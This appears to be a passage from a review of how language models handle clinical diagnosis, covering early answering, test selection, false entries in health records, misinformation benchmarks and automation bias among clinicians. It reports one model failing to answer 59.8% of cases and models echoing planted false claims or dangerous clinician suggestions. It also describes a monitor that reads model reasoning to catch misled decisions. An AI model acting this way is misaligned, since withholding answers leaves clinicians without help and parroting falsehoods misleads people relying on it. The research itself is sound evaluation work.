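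*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) examined when models stop waiting for evidence and choose a diagnosis. The researchers turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 findings each. After each finding, the model could wait for the next one or make a final choice from ten diagnoses. Three other models had marked the first point in each case at which the findings ruled out all nine wrong diagnoses. The researchers kept only cases on which all three models agreed, and people checked some of these marks.

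Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered before that point in 99.1% of cases, compared with 24.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Models did worse with reasoning mode turned on. All seven tested in this mode answered early in at least 94% of cases, and the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B fell from 72.9% to 36.8%. In Rao's study, by contrast, models designed for reasoning did better. One likely explanation is that Rao's models received a fixed set of facts at each step, while Feng's could answer before receiving the important ones.

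When software stopped the models from answering early, their accuracy in those cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, so a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem. Some models instead failed to answer at all. Claude Opus 4.8 answered early in only 11.3% of cases but never answered in 59.8%, even after it had received all the findings.

Rearranging the early findings, without changing their content, also altered the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases. Software that retrieves passages from a record and presents them in a different order might change the proposed diagnosis too.

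### Choosing the next question or test

Feng's models had no control over which finding came next. A doctor does, and choosing well is a separate skill.

In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 181 cases that it could diagnose when it had all the facts. The model started with limited information and requested more, one item at a time. After three requests, it was right in 33.1% of cases. Ling then showed it the complete case without the diagnosis and asked it to pick the most useful facts. With the top three, it was right in 73.5% of cases.

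This gap exaggerates the model's failings. Someone who has seen all the results can pick the biopsy that turned out positive, while a doctor ordering tests doesn't know which will be positive. Even a perfect doctor would therefore fall short of the second figure, which Ling treats as an upper reference point. But some of the failures weren't caused by not knowing the results in advance. A quarter of the requests were for facts the model already had, and another 16% matched nothing in the case. Offering a menu of possible requests did not improve accuracy.

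In the blood cancer study by Braitsch and colleagues, models also had to request each piece of data. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and models that obtained more of the available data tended to score higher. On average, models obtained about 57% of the data in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which contained the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Many also kept their first diagnosis. When it was wrong or incomplete, the final diagnosis was too 66% of the time, although the final round also required a more precise diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5, however, corrected all six of its early mistakes.

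A model may also hand the case to a clinician. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) had three models choose whether to make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. They used 50 synthetic patients, each presented with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the facts, for 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra didn't all choose the same action in 137 of them. With all the facts, Qwen still asked for more half the time, while Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases. The study had no answer key for the right action, so it can't show which model was too cautious or not cautious enough. But a hospital that switches models could get quite different responses to the same record.

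Yang and Wu also compared giving Qwen the fact it requested with giving it a random fact from the same case. Qwen's diagnosis was correct 43.8% of the time with the requested fact and 38.1% with the random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Results on choosing medical tests vary widely. Brodeur's scorers judged that o1-preview chose the correct test in 87.5% of 136 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini named only 28% of the examinations that patients in published case reports received in their first workup.

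The journal's cases are detailed puzzles that often lead to one decisive test, while a first workup includes many routine tests. Neither score measures whether a model can put tests in a sensible order. One plan from o1-preview listed seven groups of laboratory tests, four scans, a genetic panel and a possible bone biopsy. A list that long may well contain the right test, but a doctor still has to decide which tests to do first.

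### What a useful list of diagnoses contains

A ranked list of disease names gives a doctor little to check. For each condition, the output should also give the findings for and against it, the relevant facts that are missing, and the test that would best separate it from the alternatives. For the breathless man, it might look like this:

| Possible cause | For | Against | Not in the record | Separating test |
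|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot in the lung | Sudden onset, fast pulse | Apixaban on the medication list | Whether he still takes it; whether a leg is swollen | CT scan of the lung arteries |
| Heart failure | Irregular heartbeat | No earlier diagnosis of heart failure | Whether he is worse lying flat; recent weight gain | Heart ultrasound |
| Lung cancer | Lump on the March scan | Sudden onset | The repeat scan that nobody arranged; weight loss | CT scan of the chest, then possibly a biopsy |

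The "not in the record" column keeps missing information from being mistaken for a negative finding and gives the doctor questions to ask. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) marks models down if their requests for information are badly prioritized, too vague or unconnected to the uncertainty they are meant to resolve. A good request still gets credit even if nobody can supply the answer.

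A test separates two conditions if its result is much more likely with one than with the other. The ratio of these probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and it changes the odds as follows:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose the doctor thinks the patient has either heart failure or a clot, and that heart failure is twice as likely. The odds of a clot are then 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. A fast pulse is common in both conditions, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it barely changes the odds. If a scan is positive in 90% of people with a clot and 5% of people with heart failure, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/5 = 18. It raises the odds of a clot to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A negative result would lower the probability to about 5%, so the scan is useful either way.

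Some evidence suggests that making a model justify its diagnosis improves accuracy. Feng's team built software that follows each proposed diagnosis with a second request, which requires the model to explain which findings favor that diagnosis over the alternatives and whether any missing fact could change the choice. The model must also quote the supporting passages, and the software checks that the quotes match the patient's findings word for word. The software waits for more evidence until a diagnosis passes.

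Accuracy rose for all five models tested. Qwen3.8-27B improved from 60.9% to 75.6% and answered early in 14.9% of cases, down from 50.2%. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 34.2% to 85.3%, largely because it left far fewer cases unanswered. The software also supplied notes on easily confused diseases, drawn from other case reports. Removing these notes lowered accuracy by 9 to 14.5 percentage points, more than the 3.5 to 9 points lost by removing the checking step.

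In the breathless man's case, the most useful next step may be to ask whether he still takes his apixaban. If he has stopped, his answer would remove the main argument against a clot before anyone orders a scan.

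## Handling false statements in the record

The breathless man stopped taking apixaban ten days ago, but his medication list still shows it. The entry was true when a doctor made it, and nobody has updated it since. Other statements in a record are false from the start. A model that reads the record often cannot tell either kind of false statement from a true one.

### How false statements get in

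Copying is probably the best-measured cause of false statements in the record. Grattan and colleagues found copying errors in most of the intensive care notes they checked. Like medication lists, problem lists go out of date. They can still include a condition that has resolved or that a later test ruled out.

A suspicion can also end up recorded as a fact. One doctor writes "possible lupus", the next shortens it to "lupus", and later notes copy the shorter version. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, describe diagnostic errors that pass from note to note until they read as confirmed history. A model can misread even a doctor's reassurance. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, give the example of a doctor who, only because the patient keeps asking, writes that a cancer is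 unlikely to have come back. A model may conclude that the doctors are seriously considering a recurrence.

Another patient's data can enter the record when someone has the wrong file open or files a letter under a patient with a similar name. Reliable figures on how often this happens are hard to find.

Prejudicial wording is harder to classify because it often expresses an opinion. Humphries, Anand and colleagues (2026) warn in *Natural language processing-driven knowledge graphs for transformative public health intelligence* that notes on patients with complex needs can contain stigmatizing language and subjective judgements of behavior. Software that extracts data from these notes could present such judgements as facts. For instance, a summary could list a doctor's remark that a patient is "drug-seeking" alongside his blood pressure.

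AI tools now add their own errors to patient records. AI scribes listen to consultations and write the notes, and 27 are in use across England's health service. In August 2026 the patient watchdog Healthwatch England warned that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. Patients were often the ones who noticed the errors. The watchdog collected individual cases, which don't provide an error rate.

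In a Healthwatch England survey of 1,800 adults, however, almost one in four had found errors of some kind in their records, according to Campbell's (2025) *Guardian* article, *Quarter of patients 'have found errors in their medical records'*. Some records listed illnesses the patients had never had. Because of the errors, some patients had missed tests or treatment, and others had received drugs they didn't need. The true share with errors may well be higher, because people who have never read their records can't have found mistakes in them. But doctors might dispute some of the errors that patients reported.

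### A false diabetes entry in London

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-20s in London received an invitation to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them looked through his file. It contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps doctors' practices process incoming documents. *Fortune* reviewed his records and reported the case in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025).

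The summary appeared around the time the man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It described chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease" and didn't mention tonsillitis. It also listed type 2 diabetes, diagnosed in late 2024, and several drugs with their doses. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

Matthew Noble, a representative of the National Health Service (NHS), called the case a one-off human error. He said that a person has to review every document before the practice files it, and that a member of staff had spotted this mistake and was working on a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original. The false summary went into the record despite the review, and presumably led to the screening invitation. Anima Health did not respond to *Fortune*'s questions.

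Simple software could have caught the made-up address. The diabetes entry is harder to catch, because it names a common disease and comes with realistic details. If a model later summarized this man's record, it would probably include the diabetes.

### Why a model repeats a false entry

Developers ask models to be faithful to the record. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues told the model to write only from the notes and add no diagnoses of its own. Checkers such as VeriFact apply the same standard, labeling a claim as supported if it matches the notes. By that standard, a summary that repeats a false entry contains no hallucination or inaccuracy.

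Dropping the instruction would cause other problems, because a model that left out whatever seemed implausible would also leave out surprising but true facts, such as a heart attack at age 29. It is safer to report a doubtful entry together with the evidence against it.

Repetition makes a false entry look better supported than it is. Suppose a doctor puts the odds that a patient has diabetes at 1 to 10 before reading the notes, and that a note recording diabetes is 20 times as likely for a patient who has the disease as for one who doesn't. One such note raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If three doctors reached the diagnosis independently, the odds would be 20 × 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 800 to 1, making diabetes nearly certain. But if the second and third notes are copies of the first, they add no evidence, and the probability is still 67%.

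A language model doesn't carry out this calculation, and the text it receives rarely shows which notes are copies. The experiments below that planted a falsehood did so only once per case, so they don't measure how much repetition worsens the problem.

### Planting one invented finding

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 simulated cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a blood test for "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

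Omar and colleagues counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. Six models did so in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A warning in the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, made no significant difference.

A newer model, GPT-5, did worse without a warning and better with one. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), it adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, but in only 7.67% when the prompt included a single warning. GPT-5 could evidently recognize most of the invented details, but often didn't question them without the warning.

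The same study also tested how a patient's description affects the model's decisions, which is relevant to prejudicial wording. The team ran 500 emergency cases with 32 different social and demographic labels, keeping the rest of the text identical. GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o had done so in roughly 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. Irrelevant words can therefore change a model's advice even when every medical fact is correct.

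The 7.67% figure is encouraging, but it may not hold for real records. A model with enough medical knowledge can work out that serum neurostatin doesn't exist, but it can't work out from that knowledge alone whether a particular man in London has diabetes.

### Plausible false claims

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) used false claims that are harder to recognize. They took 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions and had a model write a false but plausible sentence in favor of each wrong option. They then asked 11 model configurations each question twice, once as written and once with one of these sentences added.

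After models read the false sentence, their average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and they got wrong 51.5% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, was the most accurate model at first, but its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 29.9% and it lost 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4 started at 81.3% and lost 36.1% of its correct answers.

Models abandoned 69.5% of their correct answers when the false sentence seemed to come from an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, and 65.2% when it was a plain statement, but only 18.5% when it appeared as the patient's own belief. This is a concern for record review because a false entry in a record usually looks as if a clinician wrote it.

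Discounting what patients said was right in this test because all their claims were false. But a model may discount a true claim just as readily. If a patient correctly says he doesn't have diabetes, and a doctor adds "patient denies diabetes" to a record with a dozen notes listing the disease, the model could easily go by the dozen notes.

Linzmayer and Elhadad used 8,627 of the same questions to compare two kinds of false sentence. One kind gave made-up clinical evidence for a wrong answer, and the other just stated that that answer was correct. They tested DeepSeek's small R1-14B, OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5.4. On a subset of 1,153 questions, they also recorded how often the model's answer did not mention the false sentence.

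| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after made-up evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Answer did not mention the made-up evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Answer did not mention the bare assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

Bare assertions misled all three models more often, and the models' answers rarely mentioned these assertions. A problem list consists almost entirely of bare assertions, such as "type 2 diabetes", without the test results behind them. A doctor's mistaken guess in the question itself could mislead a model in the same way.

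A second model can catch some of these errors if it can read the first model's reasoning. When told what to look for, one such monitor caught 78% of the decisions in which an open model was misled, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It caught at most 32% when it saw only the answers. The companies behind the leading closed models withhold the full reasoning, so hospitals that use those models would have to rely on monitoring the answers alone.

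Zhou's team tried several remedies. Warning three models that the added context might be false reduced the share of lost answers by only 10 to 14 percentage points. Longer reasoning helped GPT-5.4 slightly but made both Gemini models easier to mislead. On a set of especially hard questions, web search cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of lost answers from 81.5% to 16.1%. However, web search can refute only false claims about medicine, so it can't correct false statements about a patient.

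Adding a true statement alongside the false ones was more promising. When the prompt contained a true sentence for the right option and false sentences for all the others, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text. Models still got 18.7% of the questions they had originally answered correctly wrong, but made up for it on other questions. For a health record, this suggests including the blood sugar results along with the notes that mention diabetes.

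The questions were mostly exam-style, and a few of the added false sentences may have changed which answer was correct. Clinicians, medical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 items and found that the original answer was still correct after the addition in only 84.3%. Reviewers also examined 89 of the models' responses and judged that 34 (38%) were both wrong and potentially seriously harmful. That percentage overstates how often a false sentence leads to a dangerous answer, because at least 75 of the 89 responses were wrong, a higher share than in the full test.

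### Weighing contradictory findings

To flag a false diagnosis, a model has to detect that the patient's other findings don't fit it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SUP-MIMIC*, tested a related skill with real intensive care records. They gave 13 models up to 448 measurements and other structured facts from a patient's first 24 hours, and asked whether the patient had a particular disease. They planted no false entries, so the contradictory findings were already in the patients' records.

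The researchers paired patients. In the similar pairs, two patients had nearly the same values on the 20 indicators most closely linked to a disease, but only one had the disease. In the dissimilar pairs, both had the disease, but their values were very different. A model got credit for a pair only if it was right about both patients. Random guessing would achieve this 25% of the time.

In the similar pairs, GPT-4o was right about 67.7% of individual patients, but about both patients in only 36.6% of pairs. Llama 3.3 70B was right about both in 20.4% of pairs, which is worse than random guessing. In the dissimilar pairs, GPT-4o was right about both patients 29.9% of the time. Models also tended to answer that the patient didn't have the disease. GPT-4o correctly identified 85% of patients without the disease in question but only 50% of those with it.

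This caution may not protect against false diagnoses. These models had to infer a disease from numbers, whereas in MedMisBench a sentence pointed to the wrong answer and models often accepted it. A model that reads numbers poorly is also unlikely to use them to reject a misleading sentence.

Some of the SUP-MIMIC figures can't be right as they stand. In the dissimilar pairs, Mistral-7B reportedly judged 15.6% of individual patients correctly but judged both patients correctly in 28.0% of pairs, which is impossible if both figures cover the same cases. The answer key uses diagnosis codes from the whole hospital stay, so it may include diseases that weren't yet detectable in the first 24 hours. Most of the models tested are old, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is among the newest.

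### AI-written text read by later models

Language models write a growing share of the text in records. Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, has used one to help write discharge letters since August 2025, and Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* reports plans for a national rollout. Later models will read these letters as part of the record.

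Liu and colleagues tested what happens when AI-written text contains a doubtful diagnosis. They started with the records of 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients that predates language models. For each test, they chose a diagnosis that did not appear in the patient's record. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, then made two versions of the record:

1. **Control.** The model rephrased one passage in a note without changing its meaning.
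2. **Altered.** The model added the diagnosis to the rephrased passage as an open possibility, for example as "suspected" or "not excluded".

A second model, the reader, wrote a summary of the hospital stay from each version. The main reader was Gemma-4-26B. An evaluating model then checked whether each summary mentioned the added diagnosis. Let m be 1 if a summary mentions it, as possible or confirmed, and 0 if it doesn't. For N pairs of summaries, the propagation rate is

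π = (1/N) × Σ m(altered) × [1 − m(control)]

A pair adds 1 to the sum only if the diagnosis appears in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary of the control. If the diagnosis appears in both, it probably came from elsewhere in the record, so the pair adds 0.

The rate was 24.6% for diagnoses that often occur with the patient's main disease and 16.1% for those that rarely do, a difference that could be due to chance. Rates for five other readers ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The two readers that summarized the original records most accurately also passed on the most added diagnoses, perhaps because they captured more of the notes.

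The readers almost always kept the uncertainty, presenting the diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of pairs. Standard measures of summary quality barely changed, so a hospital that tracked only those would probably miss the problem.

A patient's record may be summarized many times. If each summary had a 24.6% chance of repeating the diagnosis, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of four would repeat it is 1 − 0.754⁴, or 68%. Each repeat would give later readers another mention to find. Liu's team didn't test repeated rounds, so this is only a rough guide.

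A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries from the main reader and agreed with the evaluating model on 22. The clinician judged only 14 of the 24 insertions to be genuine overcalls, meaning open diagnoses that the record did not support. Most of the other ten were reasonable given the rest of the record. Seven of the 14 overcalls reached the summary, and five of those seven were likely to prompt needless tests or a change in treatment. The team chose half of the pairs from those in which the evaluating model had found that the insertion reached the summary, so seven out of 14 does not estimate how often overcalls do so.

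In a separate experiment, the team added AI-written summaries of earlier notes to the records without planting any errors. This slightly lowered the quality of the reader's output compared with adding the same amount of copied human text. When AI summaries made up a quarter of the record, the reader's summary had about four more claims, and the share of claims that matched the doctor's summary fell by 3.7 percentage points. The share that contradicted it barely changed. Rewording the copied human text with AI had almost no effect, so the drop in quality was probably due to what the AI summaries included rather than their style.

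The study has clear limits. The team instructed the reader to preserve any uncertainty in the notes, so a reader that passed on a "possible" diagnosis was following instructions. About 95% of Qwen's insertions used the exact title from a list of diagnosis codes, which is not how doctors usually write. A different model's insertions were shorter and spread less, at 10.2% and 8.3%. The team used only models it could run locally, and a single clinician reviewed a small sample. The main finding still seems plausible, because it requires only that a model summarize its source faithfully.

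Hospitals could at least make AI-written statements traceable. Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, propose keeping the AI's drafts, the clinician's edits and links to the evidence, so that reviewers can see where a statement came from. This is an opinion article, and Smith works for a vendor, Accuity.

### Models that look for errors

Models can also search notes for mistakes. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on MEDEC, a collection of exam scenarios and real clinical notes. About half of the texts contain one planted error, such as a diagnosis of aortic stenosis in a patient whose examination points to a different heart disease. The models had to decide whether each text contained an error and, if so, find the sentence it was in.

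Of the models, GPT-5 was best at judging whether a text contained an error, with 74.1% correct. Two doctors who had reviewed part of the same test set scored 79.6% and 71.6%. On finding the sentence with the error, GPT-4.1 scored 70.4%, ahead of the doctors' 65.9% and 66.8%. The doctors agreed on whether a text contained an error only 69% of the time, so even experts find this hard. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

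GPT-5 flagged about 95% of the 475 texts with errors, but its overall accuracy of 74.1% implies that it also flagged about 48% of the 450 correct ones. GPT-4.1 caught 67% of the errors and wrongly flagged 21% of the correct texts. If one note in 20 contained an error of this kind, about 9% of GPT-5's flags would be right, and about 14% of GPT-4.1's.

Both models received ten solved examples that software had picked for their similarity to the text being checked. Without examples, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 28% of the correct texts. A hospital could build a set of examples from its own corrected notes, though someone would first have to find and correct the errors.

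Models did well when an error was visible within one sentence, and worse when they had to connect several sentences. This is a serious weakness for record review because the evidence against a false entry is often in another document. A note that lists another patient's diabetes may be internally consistent. To catch the error, software would have to find the earliest mention of diabetes, check whether later mentions are copies, and look for blood sugar results and prescriptions that fit the disease. The prescriptions could also be false, as they were in London, where the nurse resolved the question by asking the patient.

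## Deciding with the model's output in hand

The London nurse caught the false diabetes entry by questioning it. Hospitals expect clinicians to question a language model's output too, and to combine it with their own judgement. Ideally, a clinician using a model would diagnose better than either could alone. In trials so far, doctors with a model have usually diagnosed better than doctors without one, but rarely better than the model alone.

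### Doctors with a model, and the model alone

In the best-known early trial, access to a model made almost no difference to physicians' scores. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases in late 2023. All of them could use their usual search engines and reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Scorers graded every part without knowing who had used GPT-4.

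The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 themselves, it scored 92%. They suspect that prompting explains some of the gap, because they had refined their prompt over several attempts, while 14 of the 50 physicians had used a chatbot at most once. The 92% comes from only 18 answers, and people had already picked out the relevant facts in each case, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would perform on a raw record.

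Later trials were more favorable. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians made treatment and follow-up decisions for five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused Goh's six cases with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The model proposed its own diagnoses, compared them with the physician's and criticized both. Physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%.

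Physicians using only their usual resources scored 75%. This score comes from the initial answers of the group that later revised them, so part of that group's improvement may come from a second look at the case. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group.

Junior specialists may have more to gain. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called PULSE on 82 difficult endocrinology cases. PULSE's main diagnosis was right in 57% of them, compared with 35% for junior specialists and 66% for a senior one. Five junior specialists then reviewed PULSE's output and reconsidered their answers. Where they had been wrong and PULSE had suggested something else, they reached the right diagnosis 35% to 47% of the time. In some of the cases they still got wrong, PULSE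 was wrong too.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 less tidy cases, taken from real electronic consultations in which a generalist asks a specialist for advice based on the patient's record. In a randomized study that the team added in 2026, 101 generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had rated the possible actions in advance, and plans lost marks for including harmful steps or leaving out necessary ones.

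The physicians did better when they could use AI, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding those steps would have made the combined plans score higher than either the physicians' plans or the model's. That calculation assumes a physician could recognize the good suggestions, which is difficult. The physicians who used the model exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it, so few can have questioned it at length.

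*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies published by June 2025. In the two that scored diagnosis and management together, clinicians scored 4.9 percentage points higher when working with a model. The predicted effect in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, which is too wide to guide a hospital's decisions.

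### When the advice is wrong

Average scores combine cases where the model's output helped and cases where it misled. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the clearest way to measure it is to plant errors in that output.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

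Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those whose recommendations contained errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physician's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the patients were fictitious and about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the model.

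These averages understate the effect, because half of the cases contained no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap in the other three cases was about 28 points, and it was presumably larger among physicians who read the advice. However, every physician in the trial had access to the model. Some of the gap reflects the good advice that one group didn't receive, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none.

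Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review article, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was a simulation, not a language model, but clinicians also come to trust hospital tools after a run of good answers.

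### Citations and explanations

Source links can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though they are meant to help doctors catch errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 46 physicians in dermatology, who made 736 decisions on multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone, then read an answer from CORA, a retrieval tool running on Llama 4 Scout, along with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. After rating whether each source supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

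With CORA's output, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 (34.8%) where they thought at least one did. They also accepted correct advice more often when they thought a source supported it (76.9%) than when they thought none did (34.0%).

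The physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported the answer, so the citations may not have caused the difference. A persuasive wrong answer could lead someone both to read the source generously and to change their mind. Chanda and colleagues would have to assign good and bad citations at random to test whether the citations had an effect, and 48 decisions is a small number.

Links to a health record carry the same risk. If a model wrote that the breathless man is unlikely to have a clot because he takes apixaban, a link to his outdated medication list would seem to confirm that he takes it.

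The form of an explanation also seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

| GPT-4's output | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no help | How often they followed a wrong top diagnosis |
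|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short justifications | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped partly because its answers were more often right. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, and 65% when it listed five, counting only the first. When all three outputs were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The figures for following wrong advice are based on only four to seven cases per format.

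Even so, the result for lists is concerning because many diagnostic tools produce ranked lists. A list that also includes the findings against each condition and the facts missing from the record might mislead less, but Spitzer's team didn't test one.

### How the doctor's view steers the model

Doctors also influence models. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran 61 published hospital cases through eight models in 21 configurations. Each model received the case first alone, then with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

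The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than when working alone if the clinician's list contained it, and 5.4 points less often if the list lacked it. That drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. For GPT-5, the drop was 10.4 points with reasoning turned off and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings.

Some of the improvement is copying, since a model can repeat the right diagnosis from the list. This makes agreement between the model and the doctor hard to interpret. A doctor who writes "I think this is heart failure" and gets back heart failure as the top diagnosis may take it as a second opinion, when the model is partly repeating the doctor's own suggestion.

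Everett and colleagues found signs of this in their trial. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of a clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had received them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. The team had told the model to analyze the case before considering the clinician's answers, but had sent it both together.

Models can also repeat dangerous suggestions. Lopez and colleagues gave them next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose, and other clinicians rated the potential harm. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could lead to death, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. The average across all the models was 32.1%. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs cut the average to 5.3%, but took 20 times as much computation.

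An easier remedy was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure. This recovered the accuracy that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost to misleading lists of diagnoses, and kept the benefit of good lists. Doctors can also ask for the model's diagnoses before giving their own. This only partly works with a health record, because the notes already contain other doctors' opinions.

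### Editing summaries at NYU Langone

Clinicians can also miss errors when they are editing a text rather than making a diagnosis. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied this at NYU Langone Health with a timed test on past admissions. The hospital group ran the test to prepare for a pilot, though Becker's Hospital Review calls the study itself a pilot.

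The team took 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023. Each had two accounts of the stay, one by the physician and one by an Epic tool running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents (doctors in training) read each patient's record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve each account without knowing which was which. Eight attending physicians, who are fully trained, then compared the edited versions.

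Residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. The attending physicians rated the edited AI versions as more complete than the physicians' versions and about equal overall. They found more false or invented statements in the AI version in 52 of 200 comparisons, though the difference was slight in 43 of those. They found more in the physician's version in 19 comparisons.

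William Small, the lead author, warned in an interview with Becker's Hospital Review that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. But the residents didn't know which text came from AI, so trust in a machine is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The unedited AI drafts may have contained more errors, but the attending physicians didn't rate them. Fluent prose may also have given the residents less reason to check.

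Some errors arose because GPT-4's short context window forced the tool to summarize summaries, which often muddled the order of events. Newer models don't need this workaround, and NYU Langone has since linked each fact in a draft to its source note.

For a hospital, the amount of editing is a poor measure of the quality of the AI's drafts. If doctors start changing less of the text, the drafts may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading them closely.

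### Written cases and real records

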